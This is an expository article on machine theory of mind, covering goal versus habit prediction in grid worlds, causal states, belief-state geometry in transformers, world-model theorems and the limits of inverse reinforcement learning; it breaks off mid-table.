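# Machine theory of mind: do networks that predict other agents' actions represent their goals?

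## What it means to predict an agent and what it means to represent its goal

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute wants, beliefs and intentions to others and to use these to predict their actions. The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this capacity. In computer science, machine theory of mind is the study of programs, now mostly neural networks, that learn to model other agents by watching or playing with them. Such a network might predict an agent's actions correctly because it contains something that stands for the agent's goal, or it might contain only patterns in the agent's past behaviour.

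In a simple example of the difference, an actor (the agent to be predicted) stands midway between a ball on its left and a toy bear on its right. It walks to the ball in all eight trials. One observer concludes that the actor goes left, and another concludes that it wants the ball. The example adapts an experiment on infants by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, which Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe with the same two toys.

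"It goes left" describes a behavioural regularity, which links observable situations to actions without reference to what the actor wants or believes. "It wants the ball" attributes a goal. If the actor slips and goes the wrong way with some small probability ε, both accounts give the eight trials the probability (1 − ε)⁸. By Bayes' rule, the trials therefore leave an onlooker's relative confidence in the two accounts unchanged, as would any number of further trials of the same sort. If someone then swaps the toys, the regularity predicts a walk to the left, where the bear now is, and the goal predicts a walk to the right. With ε at 0.05, a single walk to the right is nineteen times as probable on the goal account as on the other. A situation like this, in which the actor's goal and its past regularities predict different actions, is called a conflict case.

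### Policies, rewards and beliefs

Much research on the question uses grid worlds, which are simulated boards of square cells where walls block some cells and objects occupy others. The state is the whole arrangement at one moment, including the actor's position. At each time step the actor takes one action, such as moving one cell in one of four directions. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Always going left, for example, is a simple policy with π(left | s) = 1 in every state.

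A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, for instance 1 for reaching the ball and 0 for everything else. An actor that maximises reward chooses the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching the ball on the third step is worth 0.81.

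A reward function can specify more than which object an actor likes best. Suppose the bear carries a reward of 0.85, which makes it worth 0.69 at three steps. When the ball is also three steps away, the actor goes to the ball. If a wall lengthens that walk to five steps, the ball's value falls to 0.66 and the actor turns right to the bear, although its reward function has not changed. The description "its goal is the ball" would give the wrong prediction here.

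Many actors see only part of the board, so they act on beliefs about its state that can be out of date.

The predictor may be an observer or a player. An observer network watches an actor and learns to predict its behaviour without acting itself. It may see the whole board and every move, but not the actor's reward function. A player has co-players, who may be partners or opponents, and its own moves affect what they do next. (Opponent modelling is the term for any method by which a player predicts or represents its co-players, even when everyone cooperates.) *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) draws a similar line between learning from observation and learning from interaction. An observer can correct its predictions by comparing them with what the actor then did. A player typically learns from the rewards that its own actions bring, so its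 training favours predicting others only as far as this raises those rewards.

Cuzzolin defines machine theory of mind as learning a mapping from agents in their environments to models. Each model turns an environment into "insights" about the agent, such as its intention or its likely next decision. The definition leaves open what those insights are, including whether a goal has to be among them.

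### Three things a predictor could hold

The simplest way to predict an agent is with a table that lists its action in each situation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a grid-world "device" whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations, and the table gives one action for each. One such table makes the device follow walls by having it turn when a wall is ahead and otherwise keep going. An observer with this table can predict the device perfectly without assuming that it wants to stay near walls.

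Orseau and colleagues contrast devices with "agents", which they describe by the function that the system optimises. In their grid, a device could follow any of about 280 trillion deterministic tables (4²⁴), while an agent has only four possible goals, one for each coloured balloon on the board. They compute how probable the observed moves are under a weighted mixture of tables and under a weighted mixture of goals, then use Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions. This tests which description is more useful to an observer, and it does not depend on finding a goal inside the system. They note that a purely reactive network that plays the board game Go is still far easier to describe as trying to win.

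A predictor could also summarise behaviour in numbers that have no assigned meaning. An observer network typically compresses an actor's past episodes into a short list of numbers, called a character embedding, and is trained only to improve its predictions. What the numbers encode depends on the training boards. If the ball were always on the left and the bear on the right, a number that separated actors who go left from those who go right would also separate actors who seek the ball from those who seek the bear, and training would not determine which distinction the number represented. If the toys were placed at random, a number that meant "left" would fail on half the boards. Some actors also have no goal to encode. If an actor steps left with a fixed probability regardless of the board, a tally of its moves is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it predicts the actor's future moves as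 well as the full record does.

The remaining possibility is that the predictor stores a goal variable, here with the value "ball", and combines it with the current layout to work out a route. With the same value, it predicts a step left on one board and a step right on another. The predictor may also store a belief variable for where the actor thinks the ball is.

The possibilities lead to different predictions when the board changes. In the table below, the bear carries no reward, and the new wall stands directly to the actor's left, but the actor can get around it. In the last column, someone moves the ball from left to right while the actor is not looking.

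| What the predictor holds | Toys swapped | Wall added | Ball moved unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: "from the start, go left" | Left, to the bear | Left, into the wall | Left |
| Summary with no stated meaning | Depends on what it encodes | Depends on what it encodes | Depends on what it encodes |
| Goal variable only | Right, to the ball | Round the wall to the ball | Right, where the ball now is |
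| Goal variable and belief variable | Right, to the ball | Round the wall to the ball | Left, where the actor last saw the ball |

The last column is a false-belief test, which checks whether an observer expects an actor to act on outdated information. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. In the table's version, a predictor that has only the habit "left" gives the same answer as one that follows the actor's belief. Reversing the move distinguishes the two. If the actor sees the ball on the right and someone then moves it to the left without the actor seeing, the belief variable yields "right", while both the habit and a goal variable without beliefs yield "left".

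The swap has a similar gap. It rules out "it goes left" but not "it steps towards the ball", which also predicts a walk to the right and needs no goal variable. The wall rules out that second regularity, because an agent stepping straight towards the ball would run into it. A sceptic can then add an entry for going round walls to the table of regularities. Each conflict case excludes some regularities and leaves others standing, and the sceptic needs a longer table as the cases accumulate.

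### What makes a quantity a goal variable

A goal variable must track what the actor pursues, the predictor must combine it with the layout to make predictions, and changing it must change those predictions accordingly.

A goal representation has to track the actor's goal, because a predictor that assumed every actor wanted the ball could plan routes round walls and still hold no information about the actor in front of it. The tracking quantity has to differ between ball-seekers and bear-seekers, including on boards where "ball" and "left" do not coincide, since otherwise nobody can tell which of the two it tracks. Tracking also has to leave room for error. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that correlation alone between an internal state and the world gives no basis for calling the state mistaken. A goal variable is mistaken if it has the value "ball" for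 an actor that wants the bear, and the predictor's errors should then be exactly the predictions that would have been correct for a ball-seeker.

Requiring a goal variable to combine with the layout rules out mere labels. A predictor might sort actors into "type 1" and "type 2" and attach a stored routine to each, left for one and right for the other. The label tracks the goal as long as the toys stay put, and switching it switches the prediction, but it doesn't help predict actions on a new board. The developmental psychologists Gergely and Csibra built their account of how infants understand actions on this kind of combination. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* they propose that one-year-olds relate an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation through a principle of rational action. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) states that a goal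 explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable one available towards that goal. Their proposal is explicitly non-mentalistic, so a goal variable in this sense can be just a target and a way of working out routes to it, without any idea of another mind.

The requirement about change is needed because a network can encode a quantity without using it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, and the probe recovers "ball" or "bear" almost without error. The network may still rely on something else to make its predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that decoding information from a model does not establish that the model uses it. To find out, a researcher needs to intervene by changing the internal activity directly and recording what happens to the output. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions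 of representation in neuroscience* (2024) applies the same reasoning to brains, arguing that use is a causal notion.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance, where disturbing a component alters behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the component does. Scrambling almost any active part of a network will spoil its predictions, so this shows only causal relevance. A goal variable has a much more specific role. Changing it from "ball" to "bear" should redirect the predicted route to the bear, wherever the bear is and whatever walls stand in the way, without changing the predictor's expectation that actors do not walk through walls.

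Authors use the word "represents" in different ways, and Baker and colleagues distinguish three. In the loosest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. In a stricter one, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that a simple decoder could read. The retina's output carries information about an object's identity, for example, but a simple decoder could read it only after further processing. In the strictest, the state must influence what the system does. A goal variable is a representation in this sense. Baker and colleagues do not rank the three uses, since each suits a different kind of research. But "the network represents the actor's goal" is a much weaker claim when it means that a probe can read the goal than when it means that the state encoding the goal influences the network's predictions.

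### From chimpanzees to learned predictors

Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a person facing a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. They saw that Sarah could choose correctly by completing a familiar sequence, by attributing to the person a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it, or by picking what she would do herself. They also thought that expectations rest on association in highly familiar situations and on theory of mind in novel ones. Conflict cases use this reasoning about rival explanations, which also led to a long dispute about theory of mind in animals. Premack later asked, in words quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), whether the ape attributes states of mind to another and uses them to predict and explain behaviour, which is again a question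 about use. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly describe an intermediate possibility, in which a creature tracks others' beliefs within limits without representing them as beliefs.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later formal work in this tradition, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret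 one system as an agent.

Dennett also considers Martians who predict every human movement from physics alone, down to the finger motions of a stockbroker dialling a telephone, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. In Dennett's view they would still miss something real, since countless different finger motions would have placed the same order, and only someone who sees the order as the point of the motions knows what they have in common. On his view, humans have goals whether or not the Martians notice them, so the example suggests that a predictor with enough information and computing power could predict an agent perfectly without representing its goal.

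Older computer models of theory of mind represented goals because their designers built them in. The designers assumed that an actor planned more or less rationally towards some reward, and the program searched for the reward that best explained the actor's moves. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead describes ToMnet, an observer network that learns to model actors from examples of their behaviour and is "not constrained to explicitly infer" their reward functions. Since nobody builds a goal variable into such a network, we need a proof or an experiment to establish whether it has one.

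## What mathematics says accurate prediction requires

To prove that a network needs a goal variable, we would first have to know what information about the past any good predictor must keep. We can determine this exactly with mathematics, and in the simplest case it does not include a goal.

### What the best predictor has to remember

A tally of moves is a sufficient statistic for an actor that ignores the board. Suppose it chooses among four moves with fixed probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. A record in which the moves occur n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times has probability p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ · p₃^n₃ · p₄^n₄. The order of the moves does not appear in this expression, so two records with the same counts support the same conclusions about the actor. If the observer begins by treating every set of probabilities as equally likely, the best estimate that move i comes next is (nᵢ + 1)/(N + 4), where N is the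 number of moves so far. After eight moves to the left out of eight, the estimate for a ninth is 9/12, or 0.75. No observer with the same starting assumptions can do better on average. (ToMnet's designers tested it on random actors of this kind.)

Most actors respond to the board and to earlier events, so simple counts will not do. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat the general case. They put two pasts in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities to every possible future:

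P(future | past A) = P(future | past B), for all futures.

They then prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. Any other summary that predicts equally well must distinguish all the pasts that the causal states distinguish. It may draw further distinctions, but these use more memory without improving prediction, so the causal states are the smallest sufficient summary. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, a predictor can reach the optimum from a summary of this kind under any reasonable loss function. Despite the name, causal states require only the probabilities of observable sequences, not knowledge of mechanisms.

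The theorem concerns futures of every length, so a predictor that only has to get the next few moves right can treat two pasts as the same even if they lead to different moves later. The theorem also leaves open what to predict after pasts that have probability zero, and Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two minimal, perfectly accurate predictors may disagree about those. Predicting the training data optimally therefore doesn't determine what a network will predict in a conflict case that the data never contain, such as swapped toys when the ball was always on the left in training.

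### Belief states inside transformers

These theorems describe an ideal predictor, and a trained network might fall well short of it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, compared the two. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who knows the model but cannot see its state can keep a belief state η, which lists a probability for each hidden state. When symbol x arrives, the belief changes to

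η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the new values, and dividing by this total makes them sum to one.

The same formula applies to the actor with two toys. Suppose the hidden states are "wants the ball" and "wants the bear", the actor's state never changes, and the actor walks to its preferred toy 95% of the time. An observer who starts at 50:50 assigns a probability of 0.95 to "wants the ball" after seeing the actor walk to the ball once, and 0.997 after seeing it a second time.

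In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states, and the belief states that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream (the 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to) to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

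A second source had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept information about later symbols, although it was trained to predict only the next one.

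In follow-up work, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that the geometry of such states emerges gradually during training, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how a transformer's attention mechanism alters the ideal updating rule.

The 2024 experiments used only a linear fit. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) added interventions. They gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from each of 40 artificial sources, without training the models on them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers set the probed part of a model's activity to a chosen belief, its predictions stayed about as accurate as the untouched model's.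 Writing in an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

All these sources are artificial, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a transformer that can track such states won't necessarily do so in real language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats the question as open. Its search of a pretrained language model found only one candidate that passed both prediction and intervention tests.

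*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that learned to predict the joint record of several interacting agents. Each agent was a small automaton that chose its output based on its input and memory. The researchers could read a separate belief about each automaton's memory from the transformer (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although such edits did not work well for some other processes. For five automata in a ring, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions, whereas one joint belief could need 59,048.

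Such a network tracks each of the other agents separately and uses that information, but it is tracking the memory of an automaton that has no goal. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of two signals can be written as two agents reacting to each other. Separate beliefs about "agent 1" and "agent 2" are therefore not evidence that two agents produced the data. There may be several ways to split a process like this, and it is not known which one a transformer will tend to learn.

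### When such a state is a belief about a goal

A causal state amounts to a belief about a goal when actors' futures differ because their goals differ. Suppose half the actors seek the ball and half the bear, someone places the toys at random before each trial, and every actor walks to the wrong toy 5% of the time. Everything we can learn about an actor from its record is then contained in one number, its walks to the ball minus its walks to the bear. If the difference is d, the odds that it wants the ball are 19^d to one. This number is both a tally of behaviour and a belief about a goal, and an optimal predictor of this population has to keep track of it in some form.

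Small changes to the population can stop the states a predictor needs from matching the actors' goals. If every actor wants the ball, the predictor doesn't need to remember anything about an individual actor. If the toys never move, the same tally is just the number of steps left minus the number of steps right. The predictor needs different states for two actors who both want the ball but habitually go around walls in opposite directions. It needs only one state for two reward functions that produce the same choices on every board, however much the functions differ.

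Other actors have a real destination, but a predictor need not store it separately. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (Brenner and colleagues, 2026) uses random walks that must end at a fixed point after 20 steps. In one version, the endpoint was four cells to the left or right of the start, with equal probability. The walker's position and the time together are a sufficient statistic, because they determine the odds on each endpoint. By the paper's formulas, a walker two cells to the right after six steps is heading for the right-hand endpoint with probability 0.9, whatever route it took.

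Transformers trained on these walks made the best possible predictions. Their activity after the attention step encoded position relative to elapsed time, and later layers converted this into probabilities for the next move. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, predicted equally well without computing position as a separate step. So the mathematics can determine what information a predictor needs without determining how a network represents it.

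### The compression argument

The theorem on causal states measures only the memory a predictor keeps about the past and ignores the size of the rule that turns this memory into predictions. A predictor that stores "ball-seeker" and looks up each move in a huge table therefore scores the same as one that stores "ball-seeker" and works out a route. The compression argument distinguishes the two by also counting the size of the rule.

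A 5 × 5 board can hold four different objects in 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 arrangements. The actor can be on any of the 21 remaining cells, which makes about 6.4 million situations. Naming one of four moves takes two bits, so a table listing one actor's move in every situation takes about 12.8 million bits. Four tables, one for each favourite object, take about 51 million. A route-finding program of 500 characters takes about 4,000 bits and works for every actor, because the predictor only has to add two bits naming the target. If each of the other 20 cells may also hold a wall, the tables grow about a millionfold without any change to the program.

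The saving comes from a planner that all the actors share. Such a planner needs a target as its input, and a goal variable supplies it. The two bits don't account for the saving, because a predictor with four tables also needs two bits to pick the right one. A million different training situations would fill less than a sixth of one table, whereas a correct planner also covers the situations that training left out, with nothing added.

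The argument holds only if both goals and layouts vary. If all actors had the same goal, the planner could always aim at the ball and would need no variable for the goal. If the layout were fixed, a table with 21 entries would take only 42 bits, far fewer than any planner.

Finally, the actors must plan well, because the predictor has to store or tolerate every departure from the best route. If an actor makes a wrong move with probability ε, choosing evenly among the other three, a record of its moves costs

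−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) + ε log₂ 3

bits per move once the goal is known. That is 0.37 bits when ε is 5%. At 75% the actor is moving at random and the cost is two bits, the same as listing the moves with no goal at all.

Even if all three conditions hold, a rule simpler than a planner may be enough, such as "step towards the object" on a board without walls. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, not short descriptions, so it doesn't directly push a network with room for a large table to replace that table with something shorter. The argument gives a reason to expect goal variables in some settings, but it does not prove that they must appear.

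### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues use exact formulas to score their two descriptions of an actor, the device's table of reactions and the agent's goal. Let T꜀ be the number of moves made in context c, and T꜀,ᵢ the number of those that were action i. With four actions, the probability of the observed moves under the device description is the product over contexts of

3! · (T꜀,₁! · T꜀,₂! · T꜀,₃! · T꜀,₄!) / (T꜀ + 3)!.

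This is what one gets by applying the estimate (nᵢ + 1)/(N + 4) move after move, with separate counts for each context.

An "agent" has a goal u and makes a best move for it with probability 1 − ε. The authors average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the T moves are best moves, and each situation has only one best move, the result is

π(u) = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. The likelihood under the agent description, M(agent), is the average of π(u) over the four possible goals. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)].

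For eight identical moves in one context, the device likelihood is 3! · 8!/11! = 1/165, or about 0.006. If the moves are all best for one of the four goals and wrong for the others, that goal has π = 1/9. Averaging over the four goals gives about 1/36, or 0.028. The probability of "agent" is therefore about 0.82.

This figure depends heavily on the device description's starting assumption that every mixture of the four actions is equally likely, whereas the agent description assumes that one action dominates. If the device description also assumed one preferred action per context, with an unknown rate of slips, its likelihood would also be 1/36, and the probability of "agent" would fall to 0.5. This matches the earlier example, in which eight walks to the ball could not distinguish a habit from a goal.

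Moves are stronger evidence for a goal when they come from different contexts. If the eight moves are split evenly between two contexts, the device likelihood drops to 1/35², or 1/1225, because the table has to learn each context separately. One goal still covers all eight moves, so the probability of "agent" rises to 0.97, or 0.91 with the alternative device.

Orseau and colleagues applied their method to six paths across the balloon grid. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower is better, and a difference of g between two values means odds of e^g to one in favor of the lower one.

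| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

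For the wall-follower, the two likelihoods give odds of about 100 billion to one in favour of the device. (The paper prints a log-odds figure of 17.24, while its likelihoods give 25.46, but either figure strongly favours the device.) However, the comparison included only the four balloons as possible goals, so it did not test a goal related to walls.

The result for the path that changes direction depends just as much on the choice of agents. Its agent score is 30.30 if the goal can switch along the way. If the goal is fixed, the score is 92.14 and the device scores better.

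A richer class of devices would make the contrast even less clear. If "device" covers every computer program, with shorter programs more probable, one of those programs is a planner with a goal. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of that planner. They suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which weakens this effect.

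Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, apply a similar ratio to whole policies. The ratio is how much more likely a policy is to be drawn from the near-optimal policies for a random reward function than from all policies at random. In small random environments, the most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was.

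All these scores rate the actor, so they are the same whichever description a network uses to predict it.

### What capable players must have learned

For networks that act, there is a theorem about what they must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, where every state can be reached from every other and the rules never change. The agent accepts instructions made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. Its success rate on each instruction is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

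|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and at most 0.0075 when n = 10,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Each requires a different first action, followed by many attempts at action a in state s. The agent wins the first bet if those attempts lead to s′ at most k times, and the second if they lead to s′ more than k times. A capable agent starts with the action for the bet it is more likely to win. An experimenter can raise k until the agent switches bets, which shows how many attempts typically lead to s′. Dividing that number by the total number of attempts gives an estimate of the probability that a in s leads to s′.

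Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the environment's rules with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some of the goals. They also prove that an agent optimized only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

The theorem assumed that the agent never randomises and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough.

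The extension to hidden states applies even if all states look the same to the agent, an odd consequence that Cifuentes discusses. This is because an agent with unlimited time can win such bets by wandering at random after its first move, so it needs to know the probabilities only for that first choice. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the agent no longer has to know the underlying world.

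Neither theorem mentions other agents, but a co-player can be treated as part of the environment. If the co-player chooses action b in state s with a fixed probability π(b | s), the player faces the combined probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

A player that meets the conditions must have learned these. Where the next state reveals the co-player's move, the player must also have learned π(b | s), a model of the co-player's behaviour. If the state includes the toys' positions and the toys move about, this model also covers boards with the toys swapped. But the probabilities π(b | s) do not include the co-player's reward function, and the player could store them as one long table. Any argument that the player has a goal variable must therefore rely on the compression argument and its three conditions.

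The theorem does not apply directly to co-players whose behaviour changes as they learn, because the environment's rules change with it. Co-players with different goals are also a problem, because a goal is not visible on the board. One could treat the goal as a hidden part of the state and use Cifuentes's extension. But if a co-player never changes its goal, states in which it wants the bear cannot be reached from states in which it wants the ball, which breaks another assumption. The bets would also have to refer to the hidden goal, whereas a player's tasks normally concern outcomes it can observe.

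Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A player with a partner on the 5 × 5 board could therefore satisfy their theorem while storing nothing about that partner except a table of 6.4 million reactions.

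## Whether a goal can be recovered from behaviour at all

The older models of theory of mind have built-in goal variables, so they show what such a variable can do for prediction. But the same behaviour fits many different goals, which is a problem for these models and for every other observer, including a neural network.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function an actor is maximising from the actor's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that maximises it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied actors that behave optimally. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed a related method, Bayesian inverse planning, as a model of how people infer each other's goals.

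The observer begins with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal g, it computes the value Q(s, a, g) of taking action a in state s and then heading for g. In the 2009 model this value is minus the cost of the journey, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Since actors make mistakes, the model assumes noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely:

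P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a, g)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s, a′, g)).

An actor with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a very high β almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities of actions into probabilities of goals:

P(g | actions, board) ∝ P(actions | g, board) · P(g | board).

To predict the next action, the observer works out what an actor with each possible goal would do, then averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of that goal.

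Suppose an actor stands in a corridor with a ball three cells to its left and a toy bear three cells to its right. It can only step left or right, and β is 1. For a ball-seeker, stepping left leads to a total cost of 3. Stepping right leads to a total of 5, because the actor has to come back. A ball-seeker therefore steps left with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.881, and a bear-seeker does so with probability 0.119. If the observer starts at 50:50, one step to the left raises the probability of "ball" to 0.881, and a second raises it to 0.982. Now someone puts the actor back in the middle and swaps the toys. The model predicts a step to the right with probability

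0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119 = 0.87,

although nobody has ever seen this actor step right.

In this model, g is a goal variable by construction. It tracks the actor's goal, the planner combines it with the layout, and changing it redirects the predicted route. The model has no belief variable, because it assumes that the actor sees the whole board.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared the model with the judgements of 16 people, who watched dots move through a maze towards one of three targets, A, B or C. In some clips a wall blocked the direct way to B, so an actor heading for either A or B had to walk round it, and people rated the two about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. In other clips the wall had a gap. When the dot ignored the gap and walked round, people rated B much lower early on, since an actor that wanted B would have gone straight through. A move is therefore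 evidence about a goal only in relation to the moves the actor could have made instead. The model gave the same pattern of ratings, and fitted people's ratings best when it allowed the actor to change its goal along the way.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), used such a model to predict actions after the environment changed.

### Many rewards for one policy

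The maze had three marked targets, so the list of possible goals was short. Without such a list, the observer has to consider reward functions in general. Ramachandran and Amir did this by computing a probability distribution over reward functions, but many of these functions fit any given behaviour equally well.

Ng and Russell identified the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. They suggested preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. They also favoured functions that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

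*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the zero-reward example is misleading, because constant rewards do not explain every behaviour under other common assumptions about actors. For example, a noisily rational actor chooses with equal probability among actions of equal value. Two steps to the left in the corridor then have a probability of 0.25 under the zero reward and 0.78 under "wants the ball", so the evidence soon favours "wants the ball".

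Noise does not remove all of the ambiguity, however. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes potential shaping, which turns a reward function R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns any number to each state. Along any route, the Φ of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so it cancels. If Φ is zero where the route ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. This is the same for every route from that state, so the actor's preferences among routes do not change.

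Suppose that R₁ gives 1 for reaching the ball and nothing else, that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is minus the distance to the ball. An actor three cells away then receives 1.2, 1.1 and 2 for its three steps instead of 0, 0 and 1, and its discounted total rises from 0.81 to 3.81. If it first steps away from the ball and then comes back, its total rises from 0.66 to 3.66. The detour lowers the total by 0.15 under both reward functions. One describes an actor that only wants to have the ball and the other an actor that enjoys every step towards it, but both lead to the same choices as long as the discount factor stays the same.

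Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains. Two reward functions give the same noisily rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward, or both. For example, suppose a lever delivers the ball half the time and the bear half the time, and the actor has no other way to get either. Pulling the lever is worth 0.5 whether the ball is worth 1 and the bear 0, or the ball 0 and the bear 1.

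This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the reward functions that fit a noisily rational actor all rank policies in the same order. It matters when the environment changes. If someone adjusts the lever to deliver the ball nine times in ten, pulling it is worth 0.9 to an actor that wants the ball and 0.1 to one that wants the bear. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the rules of movement, however small, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour differ in the new environment as much as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

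Adding or removing a wall changes the rules of movement, so a reward function that fits an actor perfectly on the old boards may still predict it badly on the new one. The theorem describes the worst case and allows odd reward functions, such as one that rewards stepping into a cell that a wall has always blocked. An observer that considers only rewards for reaching objects avoids that error, but it has to start with this restriction because it cannot learn it from the actor's behaviour on the old boards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous environments, where behaviour likewise does not determine the rewards for anything the actor has no chance of doing.

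### Separating the planner from the reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the actor turns its reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an actor by a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. The observer knows the actor's policy π in every situation and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

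Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π whatever the reward. The table shows five planner-reward pairs, all describing an actor that walks to the ball by the shortest route.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the ball | Picks the best policy for the reward |
| −1 for reaching the ball | Picks the worst policy for the reward |
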